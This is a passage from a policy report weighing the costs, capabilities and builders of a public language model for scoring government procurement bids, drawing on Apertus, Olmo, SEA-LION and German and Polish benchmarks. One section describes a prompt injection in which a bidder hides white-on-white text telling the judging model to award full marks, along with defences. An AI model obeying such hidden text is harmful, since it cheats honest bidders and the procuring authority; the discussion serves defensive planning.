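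The 6 million GPU-hours leave out failures, downtime and the slow early weeks. Hernández-Cano and colleagues think a team with a working set-up could realistically train the model in 90 days on 4,096 chips. That would take 8.8 million GPU-hours and cost $17.7 million.

Teams also run many experiments before the final run, some of which fail. Lu and colleagues cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computing as its final run. For Apertus, that would put computing costs at $14.4 million to $48 million.

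Even this range may be too low. Denain and Wu, who also work with Epoch AI, found that final training runs accounted for only 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024. The share was 22.6 percent at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. If the final run made up a similar share of spending on Apertus, the model would have cost between $53 million and $125 million. A public team could probably spend less, because it can copy published recipes and doesn't need to pay for unreleased products or, as MiniMax did, for a video generator.

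The Swiss team's upgrade supports a multiplier near the top of Epoch AI's range. Xu and colleagues logged about 2 million GPU-hours for the continued pretraining of Apertus 1.5 at both model sizes, but report an allocation of 9 million for the whole project. If all of that went to the upgrade, the multiplier was 4.5, although the allocation also had to cover post-training and evaluation.

### What the published figures leave out

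The table applies the same price of $2 an hour to other models' reported training time. None of the figures includes salaries or the cost of obtaining text.

| Model | Work covered | GPU-hours | Cost | Also missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus, 70 billion parameters | Pretraining from scratch | About 6 million | $12 million | Experiments, failures, post-training |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Final training run | 2.788 million | $5.576 million | Earlier research and experiments |
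| Apertus 1.5, both sizes | Continued pretraining | About 2 million | $4 million | Experiments, post-training |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion parameters | Training from scratch | 1.376 million | $2.75 million | Developing the method on smaller models |
| SEA-LION version 3, 70 billion parameters | Adapting Llama | 76,160 | $152,000 | Meta's original training |

DeepSeek-V3 has almost ten times as many parameters as Apertus but cost less than half as much to train. It uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the total is 3.3 × 10^24 operations, about half the figure for Apertus. DeepSeek also saved time by using less precise numbers, which chips process faster.

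Lu and colleagues list the $2.75 million under Olmo 3.1, a later version of the model, but the hours behind that figure match 56 days on 1,024 chips. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes another 21 days on 224 chips after the first release, which would add about $226,000 at $2 per chip-hour.

SEA-LION cost little to train because Singapore built it on Llama 3, which Meta had already pretrained and released for free. Pretraining Llama 3 at the same size took about 6.4 million GPU-hours, worth nearly $13 million. A government that budgets $150,000 for this approach is relying on some company to keep releasing good model weights.

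The formula can also reveal mistakes in published figures. Lu and colleagues report that further training of a smaller SEA-LION, with 9 billion parameters, on 200 billion tokens took 1,350 GPU-hours on eight chips. At that rate, each chip would have had to run at more than twice its peak speed. The 1,350 hours are probably elapsed time, which would mean 10,800 GPU-hours and a cost of about $22,000 instead of $2,700. Either sum is trivial for a government, but the same mistake in a large project would cost millions.

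Post-training alone can be cheaper still. *EngGPT2* (2026), the report on a small Italian model, puts the whole training pipeline at 250,000 GPU-hours and €500,000, with post-training taking only about 4,000 of those hours. The Olmo team used far more to find the best setting for supervised fine-tuning, running four versions side by side on 256 chips each for 36 hours, which would cost about $74,000. Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, can cost even more. MiniMax spent about $530,000 on it for its M1 model.

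### People, examples and machines

The Apertus 1.5 report lists a core team of 23 people and more than 90 other contributors. At an illustrative $200,000 a year each, the core team would cost $4.6 million a year to employ, more than the chips for the logged training. Competing with the leading companies for staff would cost more. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts the pay of junior research scientists at around $350,000 at OpenAI and Anthropic, and at $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most of the people behind Apertus work or study at universities, so their pay is spread over many budgets and is easy to overlook.

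Experienced engineers can also save a lot of computing time. Lu and colleagues report that good training software can double a team's efficiency, but that few people know how to build it and governments cannot simply buy it. During the Apertus upgrade, training on about a thousand chips slowed roughly tenfold whenever the team restarted from a saved copy. Engineers at the supercomputing centre traced the fault to a memory limit in the network software. A ministry renting chips would pay the full hourly price while its staff looked for such a fault.

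Training text can also be expensive. The SEA-LION team found that high-profile copyright lawsuits had led data owners to expect higher prices. For a scoring model, the largest cost may be examples marked by people. Judging by the earlier figures, an auditor's time at the Brazilian court costs about $58 an hour. If two people each spent an hour marking each of 5,000 answers from old bids, the work would cost about $580,000 at that rate, nearly four times the cost of the chips for SEA-LION's adaptation.

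A government could buy its chips instead of renting them, and *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) estimates what this would cost in Brazil and Mexico. Enough H100 chips, the kind used for Olmo 3, would cost about $8.3 million for a 150-day training run. A 90-day run needs more chips, which would raise the cost to $13.8 million. Older A100 chips would cost $19.3 million to $32.3 million, because a country would need many more of them. Electricity is less than 5 percent of the total in every case. The researchers write that Brazil's 16 percent import duty adds several million dollars, but their totals for H100 chips are almost identical in the two countries, so either government should get its own quotations.

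A country with a public supercomputer may not get a bill for training a model, but other scientists would have to wait to use the machine. Training Apertus on 4,096 chips for 90 days would take up 38 percent of the Swiss supercomputer for that period.

Running a finished model takes much less computing power than training it. Before Apertus 1.5 was released, the company OnPrem.ai helped test compressed versions and found that the larger model could fit on a single chip with 96 gigabytes of memory. Renting one chip all year at $2 an hour costs $17,520.

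The model will also need replacing. The Swiss team released its upgrade less than a year after the first Apertus. Leading companies replace theirs within months to about a year, and Lu and colleagues advise governments to plan for regular upgrades, even if less frequent ones. If a government built a model like Apertus from scratch every two years, the chips would cost $7.2 million to $24 million a year, including experiments. Upgrading the existing weights, as the Swiss did, is cheaper, but the full allocation of 9 million GPU-hours would still cost $18 million at $2 an hour.

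### Leading models cost more, and matching them costs less

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the cost of training the best models is growing by a factor of 3.5 each year. The computing used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Costs have risen more slowly than computing because a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49 percent more performance each year. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues found that the cost of the chips and energy for a leading model's final training run had grown by a factor of 2.4 each year since 2016.

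No ministry could keep up with this spending. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At that rate, it spends the $12 million that an Apertus-sized training run costs in less than three hours.

Matching the ability of existing models gets cheaper every year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that the computing needed falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates a 16- to 60-fold fall each year, based on the most efficient model at each level of ability.

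The estimates differ so much because companies rarely disclose how much computing they used, and researchers have to fit trends to a handful of models. The researchers also measure ability with standard tests, which developers can train for. If models have improved more at test questions than at reading bids, the cost of a model that scores bids well has fallen less than these rates suggest.

Better algorithms explain some of the fall. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, needs much less computing than its predecessor to reach the same accuracy. In one experiment, the predecessor needed 6.3 times as much computing in small training runs and 26 times as much in runs thirty times larger. Some of the measured progress may therefore come from large companies training at a scale where these methods work best, and a modest government project would benefit less.

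Better data may explain more, since developers now filter web text heavily and add exercises aimed at the skills they want. Better chips also lower the price of the computing that is still needed.

Developers can also train a new model on the answers of a stronger one. Epoch AI's article on keeping up with the GPTs estimates that this could reduce the computing needed several times over. How well the method works depends on the new model's size. DeepSeek's R1 model scored 79.8 percent on a mathematics competition. A model with 32 billion parameters trained on R1's answers scored 72.6 percent, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9 percent.

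This way of saving money has a drawback for a government that wants an independent judge, because it brings other companies' models back into the training. Apertus 1.5 sometimes identifies itself as another company's model, especially in less common languages, which the first Apertus did not do. Xu and colleagues had checked that their post-training data did not identify the model as another company's. They suspect the cause is text written by other models, either on the web or in the published reasoning examples they used. If a model's preferences depend on which company it identifies as its maker, as GPT-4o's did, a public model could favour a company that had no direct part in building it. The team would have to test for this, and might have to pay people to write examples that other models could produce for almost nothing.

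### Build now, or wait?

If the ministry only needs a model as capable as today's Apertus, it can estimate the saving from waiting:

later cost = cost today ÷ (yearly software gain × yearly chip gain)^years

| Yearly software gain | Today | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold, Epoch AI's best guess | $12 million | $0.8 million | $54,000 |
| Twofold, the low end of its range | $12 million | $4.0 million | $1.4 million |

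Treasuries should not count on the $54,000 figure. But even at the low end, waiting two years would save almost nine-tenths of the cost of the chips. The cost of salaries and marked examples would not fall nearly as fast.

Olmo 3 was released within months of Apertus, took less than a quarter of the GPU-hours to train, and beat it on most of the tests in the Olmo team's report. The comparison is slightly unfair, because Apertus's Swiss developers were trying to cover more than 1,800 languages, while Olmo's developers concentrated on English. It still shows how soon a newer method can produce a cheaper rival to an expensive model.

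Waiting won't save the ministry money if it wants its model to match the best commercial ones. If the cost of matching them grew 3.5-fold each year, a $12 million project would cost $147 million in two years. A model for scoring bids probably doesn't need to keep improving once it can apply the marking guide as reliably as a panel.

The best argument against waiting is that the longer a country puts off learning to train models, the harder it becomes to catch up. Lu and colleagues call this "capability debt". Computing gets cheaper, but a team learns to prepare data, recover from failures and judge results mostly through practice. Some of these researchers have worked on national models and so have an interest in this argument, but Singapore's experience supports it, because practice on two small models helped prepare its team to adapt much larger ones.

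This is a good reason to keep a team, but a weak reason to spend $12 million on a scoring model now. Lu and colleagues themselves recommend modest early investments, such as small training runs and national tests, which keep the option of building later. A ministry could adapt an open model for about $150,000 in computing and have the same people write a test for developer bias, which would still be useful after the model became outdated. Lu and colleagues also suggest setting conditions in advance for revisiting the decision, such as a change in a vendor's prices or a big improvement in open models.

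Buying chips early is harder to justify, because if performance per dollar keeps rising by 49 percent a year, the same performance will cost about a third less next year. Renting avoids that loss in value, although a government that needs chips for many other purposes may still prefer to own them.

### The bill for buying instead

Suppose a national procurement agency scores 10,000 tenders a year with five bids each. With the marking guide and instructions, an 80,000-token bid comes to about 100,000 tokens:

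10,000 tenders × 5 bids × 100,000 tokens = 5 billion tokens

At $3 per million tokens, reading all the bids costs $15,000. The most capable models cost more, and their providers charge separately for output. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so reading the bids would cost $40,000. If the model wrote 5,000 tokens of reasoning, marks and explanations for each bid, the output would add $10,000, bringing the total to $50,000 a year, or $5 per tender.

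The safeguards described earlier multiply this bill because they require 24 runs across three models. If all three models charged as much as Claude Fable 5.2, the agency would pay $1.2 million a year, or $120 per tender. It could reduce the cost by reusing text that the provider has stored from an earlier request. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens for this, so a full repeat would cost about $11,000 instead of $50,000. But stored text must stay unchanged at the start of the request, so the discount would be much smaller when the agency changes the order of the bids.

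A government that runs a model on its own computers pays no charge per token, but it still needs chips. Reading takes about two operations per parameter for each token, against six in training, so a model the size of Apertus would need 7 × 10^20 operations to read the 5 billion tokens. At the speed of the Apertus training run, that is a little over 600 GPU-hours. Long documents slow the work down: when the Swiss team lengthened its training documents to about 131,000 tokens, training ran at about half the speed of the last ordinary stage. The agency should therefore allow about 1,250 GPU-hours, or $2,500, for one reading of every bid. Eight chips rented all year for $140,000 could handle 24 such readings and have more than half their time left for writing the marks.

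The next table compares the options for this agency, in millions of dollars a year. It assumes that:

- each employee costs $200,000 a year, with two extra engineers to run an open model unchanged, five to adapt one and 23 to build one from scratch
- a trained model lasts two years and needs $580,000 worth of marked examples
- experiments raise the computing cost of training by a factor of 1.2 to 4
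- every option except the first uses 24 runs.

| Option | Training and examples | Extra staff | Running | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial model, one run | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Commercial models, 24 runs | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Open-weight model, unchanged | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Adapted open-weight model | 0.4–0.6 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.5–1.7 |
| Model built from scratch | 7.5–24.3 | 4.6 | 0.1 | 12.2–29.0 |

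The staff numbers are guesses, and the order of the middle rows depends on them. An agency that already had good engineers might pay no more for an adapted model than for 24 runs of the best commercial ones. Running an open model unchanged looks cheaper than those 24 runs, but the saving disappears if a model priced at $3 per million tokens for both input and output is good enough, since 24 runs of it would cost about $380,000.

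Most ministries hold far fewer than 10,000 tenders. For a ministry with 500, the 24 commercial runs would cost $60,000 a year, while a government model would need almost as many engineers as it would for 10,000.

Commercial prices are also likely to keep falling for any given level of ability. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that the price of reaching a given score on standard tests has fallen by a factor of five to ten a year. Better algorithms account for about a factor of three of that. Another reason, according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, is that developers can train small, cheap models to imitate the reasoning of large ones. The same progress would make a government's own model cheaper to run, but running costs are only a small part of the total.

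A government therefore cannot justify building a model from scratch for this task as a way to save money. Unless other uses share the cost, the justification has to be independence. If the model also translated documents, answered citizens' questions and helped researchers, the scoring budget might have to cover only part of the total. That part would have to be between 4 and 10 percent to be no more than the $1.2 million that 24 commercial runs would cost. The other users would have to want the model enough to pay the rest. A ministry would understate the cost of scoring if it assigned most of the total to services that a commercial model would serve just as well.

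Independence may still be worth paying for. A model built from scratch costs about $11 million to $28 million a year more than the 24 commercial runs. That is $1,100 to $2,800 for each of the 10,000 tenders, which is very little compared with a ten-million-euro contract. But the developer of a commercial model has no stake in most of those tenders. If only 200 of them are for AI products, the government pays an extra $55,000 to $139,000 for each tender in which the conflict is serious. Using an unchanged open-weight model for those 200 would cost at most about $2,700 per tender, even if all eight chips and both engineers were used for nothing else.

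## How far public models lag, and when that matters

An impartial model is of little use if it often picks the wrong bid. Publicly built models are less capable than the best commercial ones, but how much less depends on the test. Apertus answers questions about German official documents roughly as well as the best models in one large comparison, but it trails other open models of its size in mathematics and programming.

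### Commercial leaders and the best open-weight models

The testing company Artificial Analysis combines nine tests, mostly in English, into an Intelligence Index. The index gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The table compares the highest scores in spring and summer 2026, using the company's *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) and its June 2026 update.

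| Date | Leading commercial model | Best open-weight models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5: 60 | Kimi K2.6 and MiMo V2.5 Pro: 54 | 6 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5: 60 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M3: 44 | 16 |

The gap widened in two months because Artificial Analysis changed its tests, not because the open-weight models got worse. GPT-5.5 fell from 60 to 55 on the new tests and Kimi K2.6 fell from 54 to 43, so the gap between them doubled from 6 points to 12. The new tests were probably harder and separated the models more clearly. A ministry that reads "six points behind" should therefore ask how hard the questions were, and whether marking a bid is more like the easy ones or the hard ones.

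Open-weight models have since improved. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* describes Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, as the closest open models have come to the leading models since Meta's Llama 3 in 2024. By late 2026, its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, shared the lead among open-weight models with Tencent's Hy4, according to Artificial Analysis's *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*.

Both of those models are Chinese, and a government that rules them out faces a wider gap. Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* lists the French model Mistral Large 4 at 26.0 on version 5.0 of the index. Artificial Analysis's November 2026 page on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 lists its score as 65. If both scores come from the same version, the gap is 39 points.

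But half of the index measures coding and science, where Mistral Large 4 scored only 18.9 and 13.0. It averaged about 36 in knowledge work (40.6) and general ability (31.7), which are closer to reading a bid. A model doesn't need to solve research problems in physics to mark a plan for answering citizens' letters.

### Open-weight models and public ones

Artificial Analysis' *Apertus 70B Instructの知能、性能、料金の分析* notes that Apertus has no score on version 5.0 because it has no public API for testing. The comparison therefore has to rely on older tests such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. On a course page by tsamardzic, the first Apertus scores 65.2 percent and Olmo 3, which has less than half as many parameters, scores 86.4. The team behind EuroLLM, a publicly funded European model, reports 67.9 for Apertus, 80.1 for the later Olmo 3.1, and 69.8 for its own model. Apertus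 thus trails Olmo by 12 to 21 points, depending on the version of Olmo and who ran the test. The version of Olmo 3 that scored 86.4 writes out its reasoning before it answers, which probably accounts for some of its lead.

Swissinfo reports that the Apertus team's own tests also put the 70-billion-parameter model well behind open-weight models of similar size, especially in programming, mathematics and reasoning. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Swissinfo that a fully open model can't use some data, which reduces its general ability. Artificialy, a company in Ticino that uses Apertus for clients, often prefers it for translating between Switzerland's national languages, but finds it weaker than other open-weight models at tasks that require several actions in a row.

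In March 2026 Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier estimated that Apertus was "roughly a year or two behind" the major companies' models. They cited no test for this figure in their essay advocating public AI, *Canada Needs Nationalized, Public AI*, on Schneier on Security. The estimate can be checked using a German benchmark.

Bundesdruckerei, a company owned by the German state, tested 39 models on work that civil servants do (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026, *MÖVE*). The models summarised court decisions, EU laws and ministry publications, answered questions from documents, and listed a document's main topics, all in German. The table gives scores for some of the larger models, where 1 is perfect.

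| Model | Released | Summaries | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.763 | 0.692 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 0.766 | 0.691 |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 0.761 | 0.689 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 0.758 | 0.703 |
| Apertus 70B | September 2025 | 0.755 | 0.697 |
| Best of the 39 | | 0.780 | 0.704 |

Apertus came third in answering questions and tenth in summarising, and EuroLLM came fifth in summarising. Neither reached the top ten for listing topics. On the first two tasks Apertus was about level with GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released sixteen months before Apertus. By March 2026 GPT-4o was 22 months old, so "a year or two" was a fair estimate of the lag for this kind of work, though the lag was near the upper end of that range.

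The lag was probably longer for harder tasks. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy told Swissinfo that the first Apertus was about two years behind the best American models when it came out in September 2025. Without updates, it would have been about two and a half years behind by March 2026. Apertus 1.5 has since closed some of the gap, but Dalerci and colleagues tested only the first version.

The German scores may also understate how far Apertus lags the leading models. The benchmark included no leading commercial model from 2026, and the top ten models at answering questions scored within 0.015 of one another. If the tasks are easy enough for many models to do well, the scores won't show how much better the best ones are. The marking is also open to bias, because GPT-4o Mini, which finished second, checked the facts in every summary, including its own. However, facts counted for only a quarter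 of the score, and there is no evidence that it favoured its own summaries.

### From official documents to procurement

A model with a good average score can still do poorly on legal texts. In the German benchmark, Alibaba's small Qwen3 4B came first on a set of questions about short administrative passages and twentieth on a set about legal texts that averaged 5,500 words. Its score for factual correctness fell from 0.557 to 0.291. Bids are even longer, so a ministry that chose a model based on results for short passages could end up with one that judges bids poorly.

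A model's home country is also a poor guide to its local knowledge. In a second paper, *From Global Benchmarks to Local Evaluations*, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) asked the 39 models how German parties had answered 4,788 questions about their positions before federal elections. A Chinese and an American model tied for the best result, 67.1 percent, and European models did no better than the others. The paper also compares energy use and how much developers disclose, but it doesn't test how well models evaluate bids.

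*Generating and Evaluating Sustainable Procurement Criteria for the Swiss Public Sector* (Gao, Matoshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that reads official guidelines and drafts environmental and social criteria for tenders. The team used OpenAI's models because open models at the time were less reliable at working from reference documents and less consistent in the structure of their output. GPT-4o also had a weakness. It tended to write tables that were too short, so the team ran it ten times and kept the most complete table.

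### An exam for people who judge tenders

Poland's National Appeal Chamber decides disputes over public contracts, and lawyers must pass an exam to join it. The Public Procurement Office, which supports the chamber, wanted to know whether language models could help the chamber's members. So in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested three models on the 2025 exam: OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, and Bielik, an open Polish model with only 11 billion parameters.

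The exam began with 50 multiple-choice questions on procurement and civil law. The candidates then had two hours to write a judgment on an invented dispute. The researchers saw neither part in advance, kept to the same time limits and handed in the models' answers uncorrected. Unlike the human candidates, the models could search statutes, commentary and past rulings. The official jury marked the judgments out of 100, with a pass mark of 50. The researchers also gave GPT-4o the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis, and asked it to mark the same three judgments.

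| | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Bielik |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice test (%) | 74 | 40 | 70 |
| Written judgment, marked by the jury | 37 | 30 | 8 |
| Written judgment, marked by GPT-4o | 88 | 90 | 85 |

Claude's score of 40 percent is misleading because a limit on API use let it answer only 30 of the 50 questions, and it got 20 of those right. So the small Polish model was close to the best commercial model on legal knowledge, but far behind on the written judgment.

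All three models failed, each scoring zero out of 30 for its use of legal provisions. Claude cited articles that do not exist. Bielik dated its judgment before the appeal. GPT-4.1 wrote the most convincing text, which a jury member said "looks legitimate until you read it carefully", but it misidentified the legal issue and added a problem that was not in the case.

GPT-4o apparently did not take enough account of the right answer it was given. It gave each text 28 out of 30 for the legal provisions, where the jury had given zero. Its scores for the best and worst texts differed by only five points, compared with 29 for the jury's, and it ranked Claude above GPT-4.1. This counts against AI scoring in general, because GPT-4o was a commercial model and had the right answer.

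The study is limited to one case and three texts. The jury knew that AI had written the texts, though its members said this made no difference because they were so much worse than the human ones. The researchers worked closely with only one lawyer, and think that some of the past rulings they supplied may have confused the models. The models tested are also old. Karp and colleagues suggested repeating the exam with more advanced systems, such as GPT-5 Pro, and developers have released several generations since, so the scores are weak evidence of how Claude Fable 5.2 would do.

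The models did far better at formal checks, such as finding the date of an appeal or the fee paid. On yes-or-no questions about 101 real cases, GPT-4.1 was right 98.6 percent of the time and Bielik 92.5 percent. These checks resemble the compliance check at the start of a tender, so a public model could probably help with that now. But Bielik was right in only 78.2 percent of cases when asked whether the buyer had told the other bidders about an appeal, while GPT-4.1 made no mistakes. An official would still have to confirm any failed check before excluding a bidder.

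### How a weaker judge goes wrong

A weak judge's most obvious mistake is to miss something in the bid. It may overlook a certificate in an annex and mark the bid down, or accept a confidently worded paragraph that doesn't answer the question. Software that shortens documents to fit the model can make this worse. Dalerci and colleagues cut off the end of documents that were too long for a model. That is reasonable in a benchmark, but in a tender it could remove the annexes that contain the evidence.

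Other judges read everything and still give every bid a similar mark, as GPT-4o did with the Polish judgments. Price then effectively determines the winner. In the ministry's tender for a letter-drafting assistant, a fair panel gives C the highest quality mark and the contract. Suppose a judge ranked the four bids correctly but shrank the differences in quality to a sixth of their true size, roughly what GPT-4o did to the gap between the best and worst judgments. The 11-point quality gap between C and D would shrink to less than two points. D, the cheapest and weakest bid, would then win by more than three points, and C would come third.

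Marks can also change when nothing relevant has changed. A model may give the same bid 46 on one run and 50 on the next. Judges can also disagree with each other. On one of the German measures, which tests how well a model copes with irrelevant information, their agreement was only 0.42, where 1 is perfect. Averaging several runs will not help if the model misreads the same table every time.

Position bias is less clearly a sign of a weaker model. Karp and colleagues reviewed earlier research and report that models used as judges tend to favour long answers and are influenced by the order of the options, and that using a larger model does not remove these biases. In Pinkowish's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the cheaper GPT-5.4 mini both had a strong position bias. A ministry should vary the order of the bids whichever model it uses.

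The most serious failure is one a bidder can cause on purpose. A language model receives the marking guide and the bid as one stream of tokens, and nothing reliably separates the ministry's instructions from the bidder's text. A dishonest company could write in white text on a white page that the assessment is complete and this bid deserves full marks. An official would not see the sentence, but the software that extracts the text would pass it to the model, which might follow it.

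The ministry can find hidden sentences by comparing the extracted text with what is visible on the page, and can test its judge model by planting such sentences in old bids. Anyone can download Apertus, so a bidder could try hundreds of wordings on the same weights before submitting one. A government could prevent this by keeping its scoring model's weights secret, but then outsiders couldn't check the model for bias.

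### Bias against error

A public judge may be fairer but less accurate, and a small calculation can show when the gain in fairness outweighs the loss in accuracy. All its numbers are assumptions except the bias of 1.5 points, which is close to one of the gaps measured for GPT-4o.

Suppose the developer of a commercial model and a rival both bid for a contract, and the rival's bid is truly one point better. The commercial judge adds 1.5 points to its developer's bid. Its marks also contain a random error, typically about one point per bid. The public judge has no bias, but its typical error is three points. If the errors are independent and follow the usual bell curve:

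chance that the wrong bid wins = Φ((bias − true lead) ÷ (√2 × error))

Here Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the value in brackets, and √2 appears because the comparison contains two errors, one for each bid. For the commercial judge, the value is (1.5 − 1) ÷ 1.41, or 0.35, and the wrong bid wins about 64 percent of the time. For the public judge, the value is (0 − 1) ÷ 4.24, or −0.24, and the wrong bid wins about 41 percent of the time, so the rival is much better off with the public judge even though it is a poor one.

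If the developer is not bidding, the bias disappears. The commercial judge then picks the wrong bid about 24 percent of the time, while the public judge is still wrong 41 percent of the time. In 1,000 equally close tenders for road salt, the public judge would give about 170 more contracts to the wrong company than the commercial judge would.

The table shows the same calculation for larger leads and better public judges. Each figure is the percentage of tenders in which the wrong bid wins.

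| Rival's true lead | Commercial judge, developer bidding | Commercial judge, developer not bidding | Public judge, error of 3 | Public judge, error of 2 | Public judge, error of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 64 | 24 | 41 | 36 | 32 |
| 2 points | 36 | 8 | 32 | 24 | 17 |
| 3 points | 14 | 2 | 24 | 14 | 8 |
| 5 points | 1 | Under 1 | 12 | 4 | 1 |

Even when the developer is bidding, the public judge protects the rival better only in close contests. The limit is:

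largest lead at which the public judge is better = bias × public error ÷ (public error − commercial error)

With a public error of three points, the public judge is safer for C only if C's lead over A is below a limit of 2.25 points. C's lead in the ministry's tender is 2.7, so the biased commercial judge is safer. It would put A ahead 20 percent of the time, against 26 percent for the public judge. If the public judge's error fell to two points, the limit would rise to three and the public judge would be safer for C. At an error of 1.5 points the limit is 4.5, and once the two judges are equally accurate, the public one is better at any lead.

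The examples so far assume that the rival has the better bid. If the developer's bid is truly one point better, the commercial judge's bias helps the right company, and the wrong bid wins only 4 percent of the time. The public judge is still wrong 41 percent of the time. If each company is equally likely to have the better bid, the commercial judge is wrong 34 percent of the time, less often than the public judge, but nearly all its mistakes hurt the developer's competitors. A ministry that cared only about choosing the best bid would prefer the commercial judge until the public judge's error fell to about 1.7 points. A ministry that must treat bidders equally, as procurement law generally requires, could reasonably accept more mistakes if they were spread evenly.

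The ministry also has better options than the biased judge. If safeguards such as masking names or taking the median of several judges' scores cut the bias from 1.5 points to less than about 0.7, the rival is better protected with the commercial judge than with a public judge that has an error of three points. A commercial model whose developer has no stake in the tender would be wrong 24 percent of the time. An open-weight model from a company that is not involved could also be a better choice than a public model, if it is more accurate and tests find no bias towards any bidder.

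On these assumptions, the public model is better only for close tenders in which the commercial model's developer has a stake and the ministry cannot find a more accurate judge that has no stake. Such tenders are mostly for AI products. This fits the mixed approach that Lu and colleagues describe, in which governments use commercial models for routine work and keep more control over the models they use for critical tasks. A ministry could use a commercial model to score bids for road salt and keep the public one for contracts that AI companies want.

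The balance could shift toward the public judge even if public models never catch up. Suppose both judges improve at the same rate until the commercial judge's error is half a point and the public judge's is still three times as large, at 1.5 points, while the commercial judge's bias stays at 1.5 points. When the rival's bid is better by one point, the commercial judge now picks the wrong bid 76 percent of the time, up from 64, because less random error offsets its bias. The public judge is wrong 32 percent of the time. Averaged over cases in which either company has the better bid, the commercial judge is wrong 38 percent of the time, so the public judge would be fairer and more accurate in these close contests.

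## Who should build it

A government could give the job of building a scoring model to its own staff, a university or national laboratory, a group of countries, a company it partly owns, or a private contractor. The best choice is probably a small public team that adapts a model from a university or national laboratory. Companies often have more expertise and computing power, but they also sell AI to governments, and the main reason for a public model is to keep sellers out of the judging.

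A good builder can hire and keep skilled people, has the computers it needs, will maintain the model for years, lets outsiders inspect the work, and has no AI products to sell to the government. These conditions are harder to meet for some jobs than for others. The core team behind Apertus 1.5 had 23 people, while five engineers might be enough to adapt an open model.

### A ministry's own team

Government agencies sometimes train models themselves. HTX, the technology agency of Singapore's home affairs ministry, trained the small Phoenix model. The model's technical report, which Lu and colleagues cite, has only 11 authors.

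More often, government teams write the software and use somebody else's model. Shared Services Canada, the federal IT department, built CANChat, a chatbot for civil servants, this way. In June 2025, about 5,300 employees were using it for unclassified work, with open models running on the government's cloud services (Hemmadi, 2025, *Ottawa is trying to build in-house AI tools*). By February 2026, about 11,500 employees in 20 departments had signed up (Hemmadi, 2026, *Ottawa signs deal to use Cohere's tech for its internal AI assistant*).

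Many civil servants already used ChatGPT, and Stephen Burt, then the government's chief data officer, said they would keep using it unless CANChat was just as good and arrived soon. The sign-up figures don't show how many switched, because someone who signs up may never come back. KPMG (2025) surveyed 349 Canadian public servants and found that 48 percent used AI at work. Of those users, two-thirds turned to public tools at least some of the time, including 17 percent who also used tools from their employer. The other third used only their employer's tools. The survey came before most of CANChat's expansion, and it covered employers' tools in general rather than CANChat alone.

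More than 15,000 civil servants in Ontario's provincial government use Microsoft Copilot every week, according to internal documents described by Global News. But they didn't choose it freely, because Ontario bans ChatGPT and Google's Gemini for its staff in most cases.

CANChat's users can choose between OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini, a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama and Command A, from the Toronto company Cohere. An employee who switches from ChatGPT to CANChat may therefore still be using OpenAI's model, and even a full count of users would not show whether they prefer the Canadian one. Shared Services would have to publish each model's share of requests to show how popular Command A is.

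The menu is also in tension with the project's purpose. In the Government of Canada's *CANChat*, Joshua Turner, a manager at Shared Services, says the key consideration was sovereignty, with the technology subject to "Canadian law and only Canadian law". CANChat is good evidence that a public team can run a chatbot and change the models inside it, but weak evidence that the same team could train a model.

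A scoring model would not have to win users over in the same way, since a procurement agency can tell officials to use it. But if they think it is poor, some will paste bids into ChatGPT, and a bidder's prices will end up on a competitor's computers after all.

People often cite New York City's failed legal chatbot as a warning against governments building their own models. Lu and colleagues call it "internally developed" and suggest that a commercial model with controlled retrieval may be safer in such cases. But they do not name its underlying model, and a government can develop its own chatbot on a rented model, as Canada did. The failure is a good reason to test a scoring model thoroughly before its first tender, but it is weak evidence about whether a city could train a good one.

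Contractors may do most of the work on a tool that a ministry owns. Canada's procurement department has a chatbot called Procura that answers suppliers' questions about federal purchasing. Collins (2026) found in *Disguise Canadian?* that the department spent C$1.2 million on contracts with Teksystems, PwC and a subsidiary of Infosys. All three have head offices abroad, though the department had listed them as based in Ottawa. The Infosys subsidiary also manages the website where the government publishes its tenders. This does little harm because Procura only gives general information, but a scoring model built the same way would bring outside companies back into the judging.

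The public learned these figures because a member of parliament asked for them in writing. One advantage of government work is that parliaments and auditors can demand answers that a private company could refuse to give. But the process is slow, and in this case the answer was partly misleading.

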